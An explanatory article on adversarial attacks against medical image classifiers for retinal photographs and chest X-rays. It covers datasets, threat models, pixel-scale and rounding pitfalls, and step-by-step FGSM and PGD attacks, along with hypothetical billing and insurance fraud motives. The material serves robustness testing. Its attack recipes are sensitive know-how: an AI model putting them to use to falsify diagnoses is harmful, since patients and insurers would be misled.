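# Adversarial attacks on retinal photograph and chest X-ray classifiers

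## What the classifiers do and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on a medical image classifier is a deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer while the disease in the image stays the same. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that developers set by training it on images with known diagnoses. Researchers have tried such attacks on several kinds of medical image, often retinal photographs and chest X-rays, partly because both exist in large public collections.

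### The images and the diagnoses

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. It shows an orange-red disc on a black background, with the bright head of the optic nerve to one side, blood vessels branching from it, and the macula, a small dark area near the centre. Diabetes damages the smallest vessels. Graders look for very fine details such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that show up as red dots, and larger features such as exudates, yellowish deposits from leaking vessels. *Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images*, a blog post on the competition described below, gives both as examples.

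A chest X-ray is a greyscale image in which air looks dark and bone or fluid looks light. Radiologists use it to look for many conditions at once, including pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), effusion (fluid around the lung), an enlarged heart, a mass and pneumonia.

Fundus classifiers commonly learn from photographs that EyePACS, a screening platform, supplied for a 2015 competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website. TensorFlow's *diabetic retinopathy detection* page lists 88,702 images, with 35,126 for training, 10,906 for validation and 42,670 for testing. A clinician graded each image from 0 to 4, which the copy on Hugging Face labels as no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The photographs come from different cameras, and some are upside down relative to others. The organisers told entrants to expect noise in both the images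 and the labels, according to the description reproduced in Academic Torrents' *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019). Experiments on this set therefore treat one clinician's grade as the correct answer, although some of the grades are wrong.

Most attack studies merge grades 2, 3 and 4 of the five-grade scale into one class, referable diabetic retinopathy, and have the classifier predict whether an image belongs to it. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They pooled Kaggle's training and test images, relabelled them, and assigned each patient's images to the new training set with probability 0.88 and otherwise to the test set. Splitting by patient matters because the dataset includes both eyes of the same person, and training on one eye would give the network an unfair advantage when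 tested on the other.

The chest counterpart is ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, 14 disease labels and a "no finding" label. It grew out of the database in *ChestX-ray8* (2017), which covered eight findings and which its makers called "machine-human annotated", so software had a part in the labels too. Researchers have drawn at least three tasks from it:

- Finlayson and colleagues compared pneumothorax with no finding, and dropped from the "no finding" group every patient who had also received a pneumothorax label at some point.
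- Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, lumped all 14 diseases together and asked for disease or no disease.
- Other groups train one network to report all 14 findings separately, so that a single X-ray can come back positive for effusion and cardiomegaly together.

Developers usually build such classifiers by fine-tuning a network that has already learned to sort ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs. They replace the network's last layer with one that has an output for each diagnosis, then continue training on the medical images. Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, and rotated and mirrored the training images to vary them. Accuracy on unaltered test images was 91.0% for fundus images and 94.9% for chest images. The area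 under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.910 for fundus images and 0.937 for chest images.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues instead trained two networks from scratch, which reached accuracies of only 0.70 to 0.73 at distinguishing disease from no disease. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the gap, because telling any of 14 diseases from none is probably much harder than detecting a pneumothorax. The low accuracy does affect how to interpret attacks on these networks, because they misclassified between 54 and 60 of the 200 test images before any attack.

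### Scores, loss and the input gradient

One image will serve for the definitions. Take a fundus photograph with a handful of microaneurysms and small haemorrhages, which the clinician graded 2, so the correct label is "referable". Suppose the developer shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. To the network the photograph is then a list of 150,528 numbers. (The photograph and its scores are invented for illustration.)

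The network turns the list into one score per class. The technical word for such a score is logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. Say the example gets 2.0 for "referable" and 0.0 for "not referable". A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. Here the probability of "referable" is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+1)$, about 0.88, and the classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability. A network that reports 14 chest findings separately converts each score into its own probability, because the findings don't exclude one another.

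The loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) uses the common choice, cross-entropy. For a single image this is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. In the example, the loss is 0.13. If the probability of "referable" fell to 0.27, the loss would rise to 1.31 and the prediction would flip.

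Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can use the same method but hold the parameters fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the input gradient, a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the photograph. A positive number means that slightly raising that value increases the loss, and a negative number means that slightly lowering it does.

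### The size, aim and access of an attack

The perturbation is the difference between the attacked image and the original. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measures it with the three usual norms. If an attacker shifts every value in the example by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, the L∞ norm, the largest change to any value, is 0.02. The L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, is about 7.8, and the L0 norm, the number of pixels changed, is all 50,176. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, L0 is 1 and L2 is only 1.7, but L∞ is 1, the largest it can be. Calling a perturbation "small" therefore means little without a norm and a pixel scale. Attackers often fix a perturbation limit, ε, in advance.

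In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain why a shift of 0.02 can matter. Suppose the gap between the two scores is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with each weight either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who moves each value by 0.02 in the direction that shrinks the gap reduces it by 0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 3. The gap falls from 2.0 to −1.0, and the probability of "referable" falls from 0.88 to 0.27. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the gap by less than 0.01. (The calculation ignores values already at 0 or 1, such as the black border, which can move only one way.) A real network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave enough like one for the same thing to happen.

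Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack pushes the image into a class the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with five grades an untargeted attack can succeed without changing whether the patient should be referred, for example by moving an image from "moderate" to "severe". A success rate for a five-grade classifier is therefore more useful if it comes with the number of successes that left the referral unchanged.

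Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. Ma and colleagues explain that the attacker can then either estimate the gradient from the classifier's responses or attack a surrogate model and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made on one model to work on another. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried some methods that need only the classifier's confidence and others that need only its final label, such as adding blur until the label changes.

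"Black-box" can also cover attackers who know a fair amount about the target. Finlayson and colleagues built their black-box attacks on a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target, so their attacker knew a good deal about the target's design but nothing about its parameters.

### When a changed image counts as adversarial

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the usual definition as a pair of conditions on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a perturbation $\delta$ and a classifier $f$:

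$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta) \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ is a distance such as one of the norms. The label $y$ is the same before and after. The definition takes for granted that the old diagnosis still fits the new image, and this is the condition that carries the weight. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, on tracings of the heart, has it in plain words: the perturbations "do not change the semantic content".

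In the example, a shift of 0.02 leaves every microaneurysm in place. A clinician would still grade the photograph 2, so "not referable" is a mistake and the image is adversarial. If someone instead paints over each microaneurysm and haemorrhage with the colour of the surrounding retina, the classifier again outputs "not referable", but a clinician would now agree. The patient may come to the same harm, but this forgery should not count as an adversarial success because the classifier has made no error that better training could remove. The same is true of inserting a lesion into a photograph of a healthy retina.

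Images from generative models may or may not count as attacks. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* describes a test of one diagnosis model on original images and on versions made by a generative adversarial network (a network trained to produce realistic pictures). Someone has to decide what diagnosis a generated image supports before anyone can score the classifier's answer.

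The distance limit is an imperfect stand-in for the requirement that the diagnosis stay the same. Dong and colleagues point out that the regions that decide a medical diagnosis often take up only a few pixels. Painting out a microaneurysm can therefore be a very small change in L0 or L2 and still make a grade 1 eye look like grade 0. A limit on L∞ guards against this better, since a visible red dot usually differs from its surroundings by more than 0.02. Conversely, rotating the whole photograph by 90 degrees changes most of its pixel values without changing the diagnosis. Heavy blur can erase the fine lesions, and the image then no longer has a correct reading to preserve.

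An attack also counts only if the classifier classified the original image correctly and the original diagnosis is firm. If the classifier was already wrong, the attack has no correct prediction to change. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks. For an eye on the border between grades 1 and 2, a changed prediction may be as reasonable as a second specialist's grade.

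### From photographs of objects to medical images

People were evading classifiers well before neural networks dominated image recognition. Finlayson and colleagues trace the practice at least to spammers, who added innocent words to get past filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a chosen wrong label. Using changes hardly anyone could see, they made AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

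Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. A simple network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable. Perturbations chosen to fool the network had about a sixteenth of the noise's spread, yet they made it misclassify every digit. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the weighted-sum explanation and a way to compute a perturbation in a single step from the input gradient, which took little enough computation for anyone to run.

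Medical studies of adversarial attacks appeared close together in the spring and summer of 2018. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) believed their paper, *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, was the first such study in medical image computing. They worked on skin lesions and brain scans, and used attacks as a harder test than ordinary accuracy rather than to study fraud. Two of their skin classifiers had similar accuracy on clean images, 81% and 80%, but averaged 63% and 56% under attack.

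Finlayson and colleagues posted their preprint in the same month, April. They attacked classifiers of fundus photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, and reported that the attacks worked on all three. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues followed in July with ten attack methods on chest X-rays. They knew of only one method that had been tried on chest X-rays before.

*Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, April 2018) compared two designs for detecting referable retinopathy. One diagnoses directly from the image, while the other runs a separate detector for each type of lesion and combines their outputs. A later review, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), reports that adversarial images reduced accuracy by 45% for the direct design and 0.6% for the lesion-based one.

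The gap is striking, but there are two reasons for caution. Shah and colleagues made the altered images using a direct network, so they never tested the lesion-based system against perturbations designed for it. Also, three of the paper's authors worked at IDx, which makes retinal diagnosis software, and the review credits the lesion-based design to another author, Abràmoff. Work on new attacks has continued since, including *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026).

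### Who might gain

Most people who attack these classifiers are researchers testing them. The argument that criminals might also attack them comes mainly from Finlayson and colleagues. They based it on American health care, where spending was $3.3 trillion in 2016 and, by one estimate, fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

Their billing case is that American doctors often earn more when they perform more procedures. A dermatologist in Florida went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. An insurer could decide to pay only when a classifier confirms the disease, and a dishonest doctor could then perturb the images to get that confirmation. The same incentive applies to chest X-rays, because a positive result often justifies a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, all of which pay better.

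Insurers might want the opposite error, a false negative. If official rules required them to cover eye surgery for every patient whose retinopathy a classifier confirms, an insurer that handles the files could perturb mildly positive photographs, much like the example above, until the classifier labels them negative. Finlayson and colleagues name vitrectomy as the surgery, which is a doubtful detail because surgeons usually reserve it for advanced disease, but the insurer would have the same incentive with any costly follow-up.

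The sums are larger in drug trials. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. Regulators already accept some imaging measurements, such as the amount of tumour visible in the chest, as evidence that a drug works. If an algorithm made these measurements, a company could bias the result and still publish the images for anyone to inspect.

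All these cases depend on an algorithm deciding whether a payment or an approval is granted. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would come to require this. The argument depends on that forecast being right.

Their more convincing reasons for thinking medicine is especially vulnerable are technical. Technicians take medical images in fixed positions with fixed exposure, so a perturbation doesn't have to work across changes in angle and light, as it would on a road sign. Nearly all the successful published systems are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known networks, which helps an attacker build a good surrogate model. And when a perturbed image is a borderline case, the classifier's wrong answer looks to a human reviewer like an honest disagreement.

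Other reasons would apply to almost any fraud or software flaw in a hospital: many people handle the images, record systems don't share common checks, and updates take years. (In 2013 most American hospitals were still using a diagnosis coding scheme from 1978.)

For someone who can alter image files, sending in another patient's diseased retina is easier than computing a perturbation, but it is also easier to detect. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal images and X-rays are about as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, and could search past claims for the same eye under another name. Either check would catch a swapped image, at least if the fraud went on for long, but would miss a perturbation, which leaves the vessels and bones that identify the patient in place.

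Identity checks can catch a swapped image if somebody runs them, but they do less against other shortcuts. A forger can pass an identity check by painting a lesion into the patient's own photograph, though a specialist who looks carefully may notice it. Someone with access to the records system may be able to change the classifier's result without altering the image. Adversarial perturbation is the natural choice only for an attacker who can alter the image before it reaches the classifier, can't alter the result, and expects both identity checks and human review.

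### Attacks outside the laboratory

A motive to attack a classifier in clinical use doesn't show that anyone has done so. When the follow-up article appeared in *Science* in March 2019, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre with two of the article's authors on its staff, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". That statement is about adversarial examples of every kind and doesn't cover the years since 2019.

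Finlayson and colleagues put their own cases under the heading "Hypothetical examples". Finlayson writes in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that pushback against the first preprint led to a revision, and that they set out in the *Science* article to look for precedents in the existing health system. In the abstract of that article, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues say only that these weaknesses "could prove important". Four years later, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski still called the insurer's case hypothetical.

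In the 2018 preprint, the closest real practice to an attack on an image classifier is in medical billing. Some providers choose combinations of billing codes to draw the highest payment, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this is arguably already an adversarial attack on the software that decides reimbursement. The practice shows that people will shape inputs to suit an algorithm when money depends on the output. It would be hard to tell from an X-ray alone whether someone had done the same to it, because the error from a well-made perturbation of a borderline case looks like an ordinary misreading.

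## Preparing the classifier, the images and the perturbation scale

Before attacking a classifier, a tester needs a fixed copy of it, images from patients who were not in its training data, and a record of its predictions on the unaltered images.

### Fixing the model and recording clean results

The fixed copy has to include everything that turns an image file into a diagnosis: the parameters, the code that resizes and rescales the image, and the threshold above which a probability counts as positive. Ma and colleagues froze their networks when training ended and then attacked them. Thresholds need particular care in chest networks that report many findings. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, gave each finding its own threshold, and moving one changes which images count as correctly classified.

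Anything random in the network should be turned off during testing. The networks that Ma and colleagues trained contain a dropout layer, which sets a random fifth of the values passing through it to zero during training. If it stayed on during a test, the prediction for the same photograph could change without any attack.

Finlayson and colleagues split both their fundus photographs and their chest X-rays by patient. For the X-rays, each patient had a 0.85 probability of being assigned to the training set. Ma and colleagues kept 10,644 fundus photographs and 8,383 chest X-rays for testing. They then used four-fifths of these images to train detectors of attacked images and the rest to test the detectors. Anyone who plans to train a model on attacked images needs a similar second split, also by patient.

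The record of the classifier's results on unperturbed images should include the prediction for each image and more than one summary metric. The two-class chest X-ray network in Ma and colleagues' study had an accuracy of 94.0% but an AUROC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Very unequal class sizes can produce this combination. A successful attack on a network that ranks X-rays so poorly is weak evidence that the attack would work on better networks.

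### Starting from correctly classified images

Suppose a classifier gets 910 of 1,000 test images right, about the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' fundus network. An attack turns 455 of the 910 correct predictions into errors, and the 90 original errors remain. Robust accuracy is 455 out of 1,000, or 45.5%. The attack's success rate is 455 out of 910, or 50%, because only the 910 correct predictions could be turned into errors.

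Ghamizi and colleagues describe a different convention, in which the success rate is one minus the accuracy on attacked images. Here that gives 54.5%, which counts 90 errors the classifier already made before the attack. By this measure, an attack that did nothing would score 9% here and 27% to 30% on the error-prone chest networks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues.

If the attack leaves the wrong predictions wrong, a reader can recover the proper rate from two published accuracies:

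$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{robust}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Ma and colleagues mention selecting correctly classified images only when describing their detection tests, but they report clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack. Their simplest attack cut accuracy on chest X-rays from 93.99% to 1.90%, so it made 98% of the correct predictions wrong.

An attack's effect can't be calculated without the network's accuracy on unattacked images. Ghamizi and colleagues drew 5,120 images at random from each test set and counted how often the network's top-ranked finding matched the label. A network trained on CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection, scored 1.6% on ChestX-ray14 images when the perturbations were made on that network, and 1.3% to 1.4% when they were made on five other networks, although attacks normally work better against a network the attacker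 can inspect. The table has no row for unattacked images, so much of the failure may have been there before the attack.

Using only correctly classified images makes it harder to compare classifiers, because each one classifies a different set correctly. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) used 100 everyday photographs that four networks all classified correctly. This tests every network on the same images, but those images are probably the easy ones, and attacks on them may succeed less often. It is safer to also report clean and robust accuracy on all the test images.

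### Writing down what the attacker knows and may change

A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. Ghamizi and colleagues surveyed 16 peer-reviewed chest X-ray studies, and only five of them tested an attacker with less than full access.

Labels such as "black-box" and "graybox" are too loose to serve as a threat model. Ghamizi and colleagues list Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack as "graybox". Bu and colleagues found that several attacks published as black-box use the target's code for rescaling pixels, which an outsider wouldn't have. It is clearer to state whether the attacker has access to the architecture, the parameters, the training images and the preprocessing, whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the final label, and how many images the attacker may submit.

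The threat model also has to specify where the attacker makes the change. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive can alter the stored file. Changing the resized image requires access to the inside of the classifier's software, and changing the network's numerical input requires control of the running program. Attacks on the network's input are useful as a worst case, but they don't show that an altered file would have the same effect.

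### From the stored file to the network's input

If the invented fundus photograph from earlier is stored at 896 by 896 pixels, the software can shrink it to 224 by 224 by averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels. Raising one stored pixel by 1 then raises the block's average by only a sixteenth, and a fine pattern of equal rises and falls cancels out. A perturbation computed at 224 by 224 survives the averaging if the attacker repeats each value across its block. Resizing methods that blend neighbouring blocks would partly blur it.

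Cropping an image removes any adversarial change outside the area kept. Ma and colleagues report centre-cropping their images to 224 by 224 pixels. Someone repeating the work needs to know whether the team shrank the images first, because cropping a 1,024 by 1,024 chest X-ray to that size would keep only about 5% of its area.

Clipping forces each pixel value back into the range an image file can hold. Without it, the network could receive border pixels darker than black. The clipping bounds must match the pixel scale. Users set them, along with the perturbation limit, in CleverHans, the attack software that Finlayson and colleagues used. If a tester clips to between 0 and 1 when the pixels run from −1 to 1, everything darker than mid-grey becomes mid-grey. The classifier may well fail on that image because of the clipping error rather than a small perturbation.

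Networks pretrained on ImageNet expect three colour channels, so developers of chest X-ray classifiers usually copy the grey image three times. An attack that changes each copy separately produces a faintly coloured X-ray. If the software then averages the channels to save a greyscale file, changes of +1, +1 and −1 to a pixel average to a third of a grey level. The attack should therefore apply the same change to all three copies.

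### Converting a limit into grey levels

An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. One step is a grey level, and the same word will do for a step in one colour channel. If the software rescales the pixels to run from $a$ to $b$, a limit ε corresponds to

$$g = \frac{255\,\epsilon}{b-a}$$

grey levels. A limit of 1/255 is therefore one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1, and half a grey level if they run from −1 to 1. Some networks keep the original steps and only subtract an average, so that a limit of 1 is one grey level. Bu and colleagues report that Keras, a common software library, uses the −1 to 1 scale for one family of networks (Inception) and subtraction for another (ResNet).

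| Published limit | Pixels 0 to 1 | Pixels −1 to 1 | Original steps, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3/255 (Ma and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 1/255 (Ma and colleagues) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 5/255 (Ma and colleagues) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 (Finlayson and colleagues) | 5.1 | 2.55 | 0.02 |

*All converted values are in grey levels.*

Ma and colleagues rescale their images to between −1 and 1 but don't say whether ε refers to that scale. Their formulas add the perturbation to the network's input, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it does. The perturbations would then be smaller than if ε referred to the original scale.

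Finlayson and colleagues' paper also omits the scale, and CleverHans users choose it themselves. (IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide to the same attack in another library, tells users to match the range of their data.) Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet in Keras, so the last column's limit of a fiftieth of a grey level is possible in principle, but it seems far too small for perturbations that also fooled a separately trained network. Their limit was probably 2.55 or 5.1 grey levels, which is between about 2.5 and 10 times the 1/255 limit of Ma and colleagues, depending on which reading is right for each study.

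Other studies write the limit as a whole number. A results table in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* lists ε as 10 for chest X-rays, without giving the pixel scale. Under attack, the accuracy of its 50-layer network fell from 89.9% to 61.1%. If the 10 means ten grey levels, that network did far better than Ma and colleagues' chest network, whose accuracy fell to zero at one grey level or less. The difference could come from the networks, the strength of the attacks or the units, and nobody can compare the two results until the units are known.

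### What saving does to a small change

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel to a whole number. If the original values are also whole numbers, rounding removes every change smaller than half a grey level, so a pixel raised from 120 to 120.3 returns to 120. A limit of 0.3/255 allows changes of at most 0.3 grey levels on a 0 to 1 scale and 0.15 on a −1 to 1 scale, and saving removes them all. At that limit, the strongest attacks in Ma and colleagues' study cut two-class chest accuracy from 94.0% to about 0.5%, but for whole-number originals this result applies only to an attacker who can write to the network's input. At 1/255 on the −1 to 1 scale, each full-sized change is exactly half a grey level, and the outcome depends on how the software rounds ties.

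Bu and colleagues ran 20 published attack tools at their default settings on everyday photographs and handwritten digits, converted the results back to whole-number images and classified them again. Fourteen of the tools then succeeded less often. The success rate fell from 100% to 23% for DeepFool and from 100% to 10% for the Carlini and Wagner attack, both of which are designed to find very small changes. An attack that changes pixels by whole grey levels succeeded as often as before.

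The 10% figure is consistent with the original paper. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, and when rounding breaks it, they can repair it by searching further over images with whole-number pixel values. Someone who runs the released code without checking the saved image may get much worse results.

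The method of rounding also affects whether an attack still works after the image is saved. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, saved small everyday photographs altered with the Carlini and Wagner attack. On one network, 24% still fooled the classifier after ordinary rounding, compared with 89% when the software dropped the decimals. This is probably because dropping decimals turns 119.9 into 119, so a tiny decrease from 120 becomes a whole grey level. When they instead rounded each value in the direction that raises the loss, 99% succeeded. These last two methods can make the saved change larger than the attacker's original limit.

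Even ordinary rounding can push a perturbation over its limit, since a change of 2.55 grey levels rounds to 3. The simplest remedy is to set the limit at a whole number of grey levels. When Bu and colleagues replaced a limit of 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels, with 76/255, the small loss they had seen with that attack disappeared. Whatever the limit, the tester should save each attacked image, load it through the classifier's normal software, and measure the prediction and the perturbation again.

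### When smaller changes survive

The half-level rule assumes that the original pixels are whole numbers and that the file stores 8 bits per value. Resizing breaks the first assumption. If averaging produces 120.4, the unaltered image saves as 120, but adding 0.3 gives 120.7, which saves as 121. If the fractions are evenly spread, adding 0.3 will move about 30% of pixels by a whole grey level in the direction the attacker wants, and the rest won't move.

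An attacker who edits the larger stored file can also produce fractional changes in the resized image by changing pixels in whole grey levels. In the 896-pixel photograph, raising five of the 16 pixels in a block by one grey level raises the block's average by 0.31. This change reaches the network if the software keeps fractions after resizing.

Files with more bits have finer steps. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, often stores X-rays with 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. At that depth, a change of 0.3/255 of the full range is almost five steps and easily survives saving, although later software may reduce the image to 8 bits. According to Zhu and colleagues, PNG files can hold 8 or 16 bits and TIFF files can hold fractions. The copies of ChestX-ray14 that researchers download are 8-bit PNG files, so the rule applies to them at full size.

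The Kaggle fundus photographs are in JPEG format, which needs a separate test. JPEG stores rounded strengths of wave patterns rather than pixel values, so saving can erase a change of several grey levels or alter pixels that the attacker left alone. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) treats this rounding as a possible filter for perturbations. In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), stronger compression restored accuracy on attacked everyday photographs up to a point, then reduced it by damaging the images, so results from one quality setting may not hold at another.

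### What a test report must state

- The model version, its preprocessing in order, and its decision thresholds.
- How the tester separated patients, the clean accuracy and AUROC, and how many images of each class the model classified correctly.
- The denominator of every success rate.
- What the attacker knows, what answers the attacker sees, and how many images the attacker may submit.
- Where in the chain the change happens, with the file format, bit depth and any JPEG quality setting.
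- The norm, the limit and its pixel scale, with any L∞ limit also in grey levels.
- Whether the success rate and the size of the change come from images that the tester saved and reloaded.

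## Raising the loss within a fixed limit

With the classifier frozen and the limit converted to grey levels, a tester can look for the most damaging image within that limit. Ma and colleagues write the search as a maximisation:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(h(x'), y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $h$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss. Every pixel must also stay within the range that an image file can hold. An attack that works this way is a fixed-limit attack. (Minimum-perturbation attacks, which let the size vary and look for the smallest change that works, come in the next section.)

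Nobody can try every image within the limit. Even with a limit of one grey level, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph can go down, stay the same or go up, which gives $3^{150{,}528}$ images. Practical attacks therefore search for an image with a high loss and can miss the one with the highest. A successful attack proves that a harmful image exists, but an attack can fail either because the classifier is robust or because the search was poor.

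Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the worst case may not represent real medical use, and instead estimate how often a random disturbance changes the prediction. This estimate is useful to a hospital worried about blur or bad lighting, but it is little help in judging the risk from an attacker. A network can withstand almost every random change within a limit and still fail on the one an attacker computes, as the weighted-sum example in the first section showed.

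### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation. If $g$ is the input gradient at the original image and $\delta$ is a small perturbation, then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose the best change for each value separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best allowed change is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative, the best is $-\epsilon$. The attacked image is therefore

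$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. The attack needs only one gradient computation per image. An L2 limit leads to a different answer, $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, which changes the most sensitive pixels the most. Some software calls the general version the fast gradient method, or FGM.

A linear classifier shows how much one step can do. Suppose it has two classes and 150,528 inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For a particular photograph, the correct class has a score of 4 and the other class has a score of 0, so the probability of the correct class is 0.98. The attacker moves every value by 1/255, one grey level, in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

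$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

to about −1.9, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.13. (As before, this ignores values that are already at 0 or 1.) A limit of 0.68 grey levels would have been enough to change the prediction.

In this example, the straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.11, but the loss rises from 0.02 to 2.04 because cross-entropy gets steeper as the probability of the correct class falls. The direction is still the best possible one, since no other perturbation within the limit can lower the score further. The score is linear, so the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, and twenty small steps would end at the same image as one large step.

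In a real network, the sign of the gradient at a pixel can change as the attack alters the image. Raising a pixel by a tenth of a grey level may increase the loss, while raising it by a whole grey level, with all the other pixels changing too, may reduce it. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image, so it can't correct for this.

### Many small steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, α, and computes a new gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start and a rule that brings the image back whenever it leaves the limit. ("Descent" is a historical name: the attack goes down the negative of the loss, which is the same as going up the loss.) A PGD attack with an L∞ limit runs as follows:

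1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value of the original image. BIM skips this and starts from the original.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: return any value that is more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip: return any value outside the file's range to the nearest end of that range.
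6. Repeat from the second step until the planned number of steps is complete.

With a limit of 2 grey levels, a pixel that starts at grey level 120 can move between 118 and 122. Suppose the step is 0.5 and the random start puts the pixel at 121.3. If the gradient is positive twice in a row, the pixel moves to 121.8 and then to 122.3, and projection returns it to 122. The other pixels have also changed, so the gradient at this pixel may now be negative, in which case the next step moves it back to 121.5. A pixel that starts at 254 has less room, because clipping stops it at 255.

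With an L2 limit, if the perturbation's length exceeds ε, the attacker projects it back to the limit by shrinking all of it by the same factor.

The step size α and the number of steps have to suit the limit ε. Ma and colleagues give the usual range for α as at least ε divided by the number of steps, and less than ε. Their BIM attack took 40 steps of ε/40, so a pixel reached the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of ε/10, a total of 2ε, which is enough to move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range to the other.

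*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), a paper on general image recognition, lists PGD settings that fall short of this, with five steps of 2/255 and a limit of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is 25.5 grey levels, but the steps add up to only 10. After a random start, about three in ten pixel values would finish on the wrong side of the original even if the gradient pointed the same way at every step, so the attack is much weaker than its limit suggests. The same table gives BIM ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, which is ample.

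The attack starts from a random point because the gradient at the original image may be close to zero, or may lead to a small local peak in the loss. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks, treats the random start as the difference between PGD and BIM. It also describes a variant with momentum, which adds part of the earlier gradients to each new one. This steadies the direction and can carry the image past a small peak.

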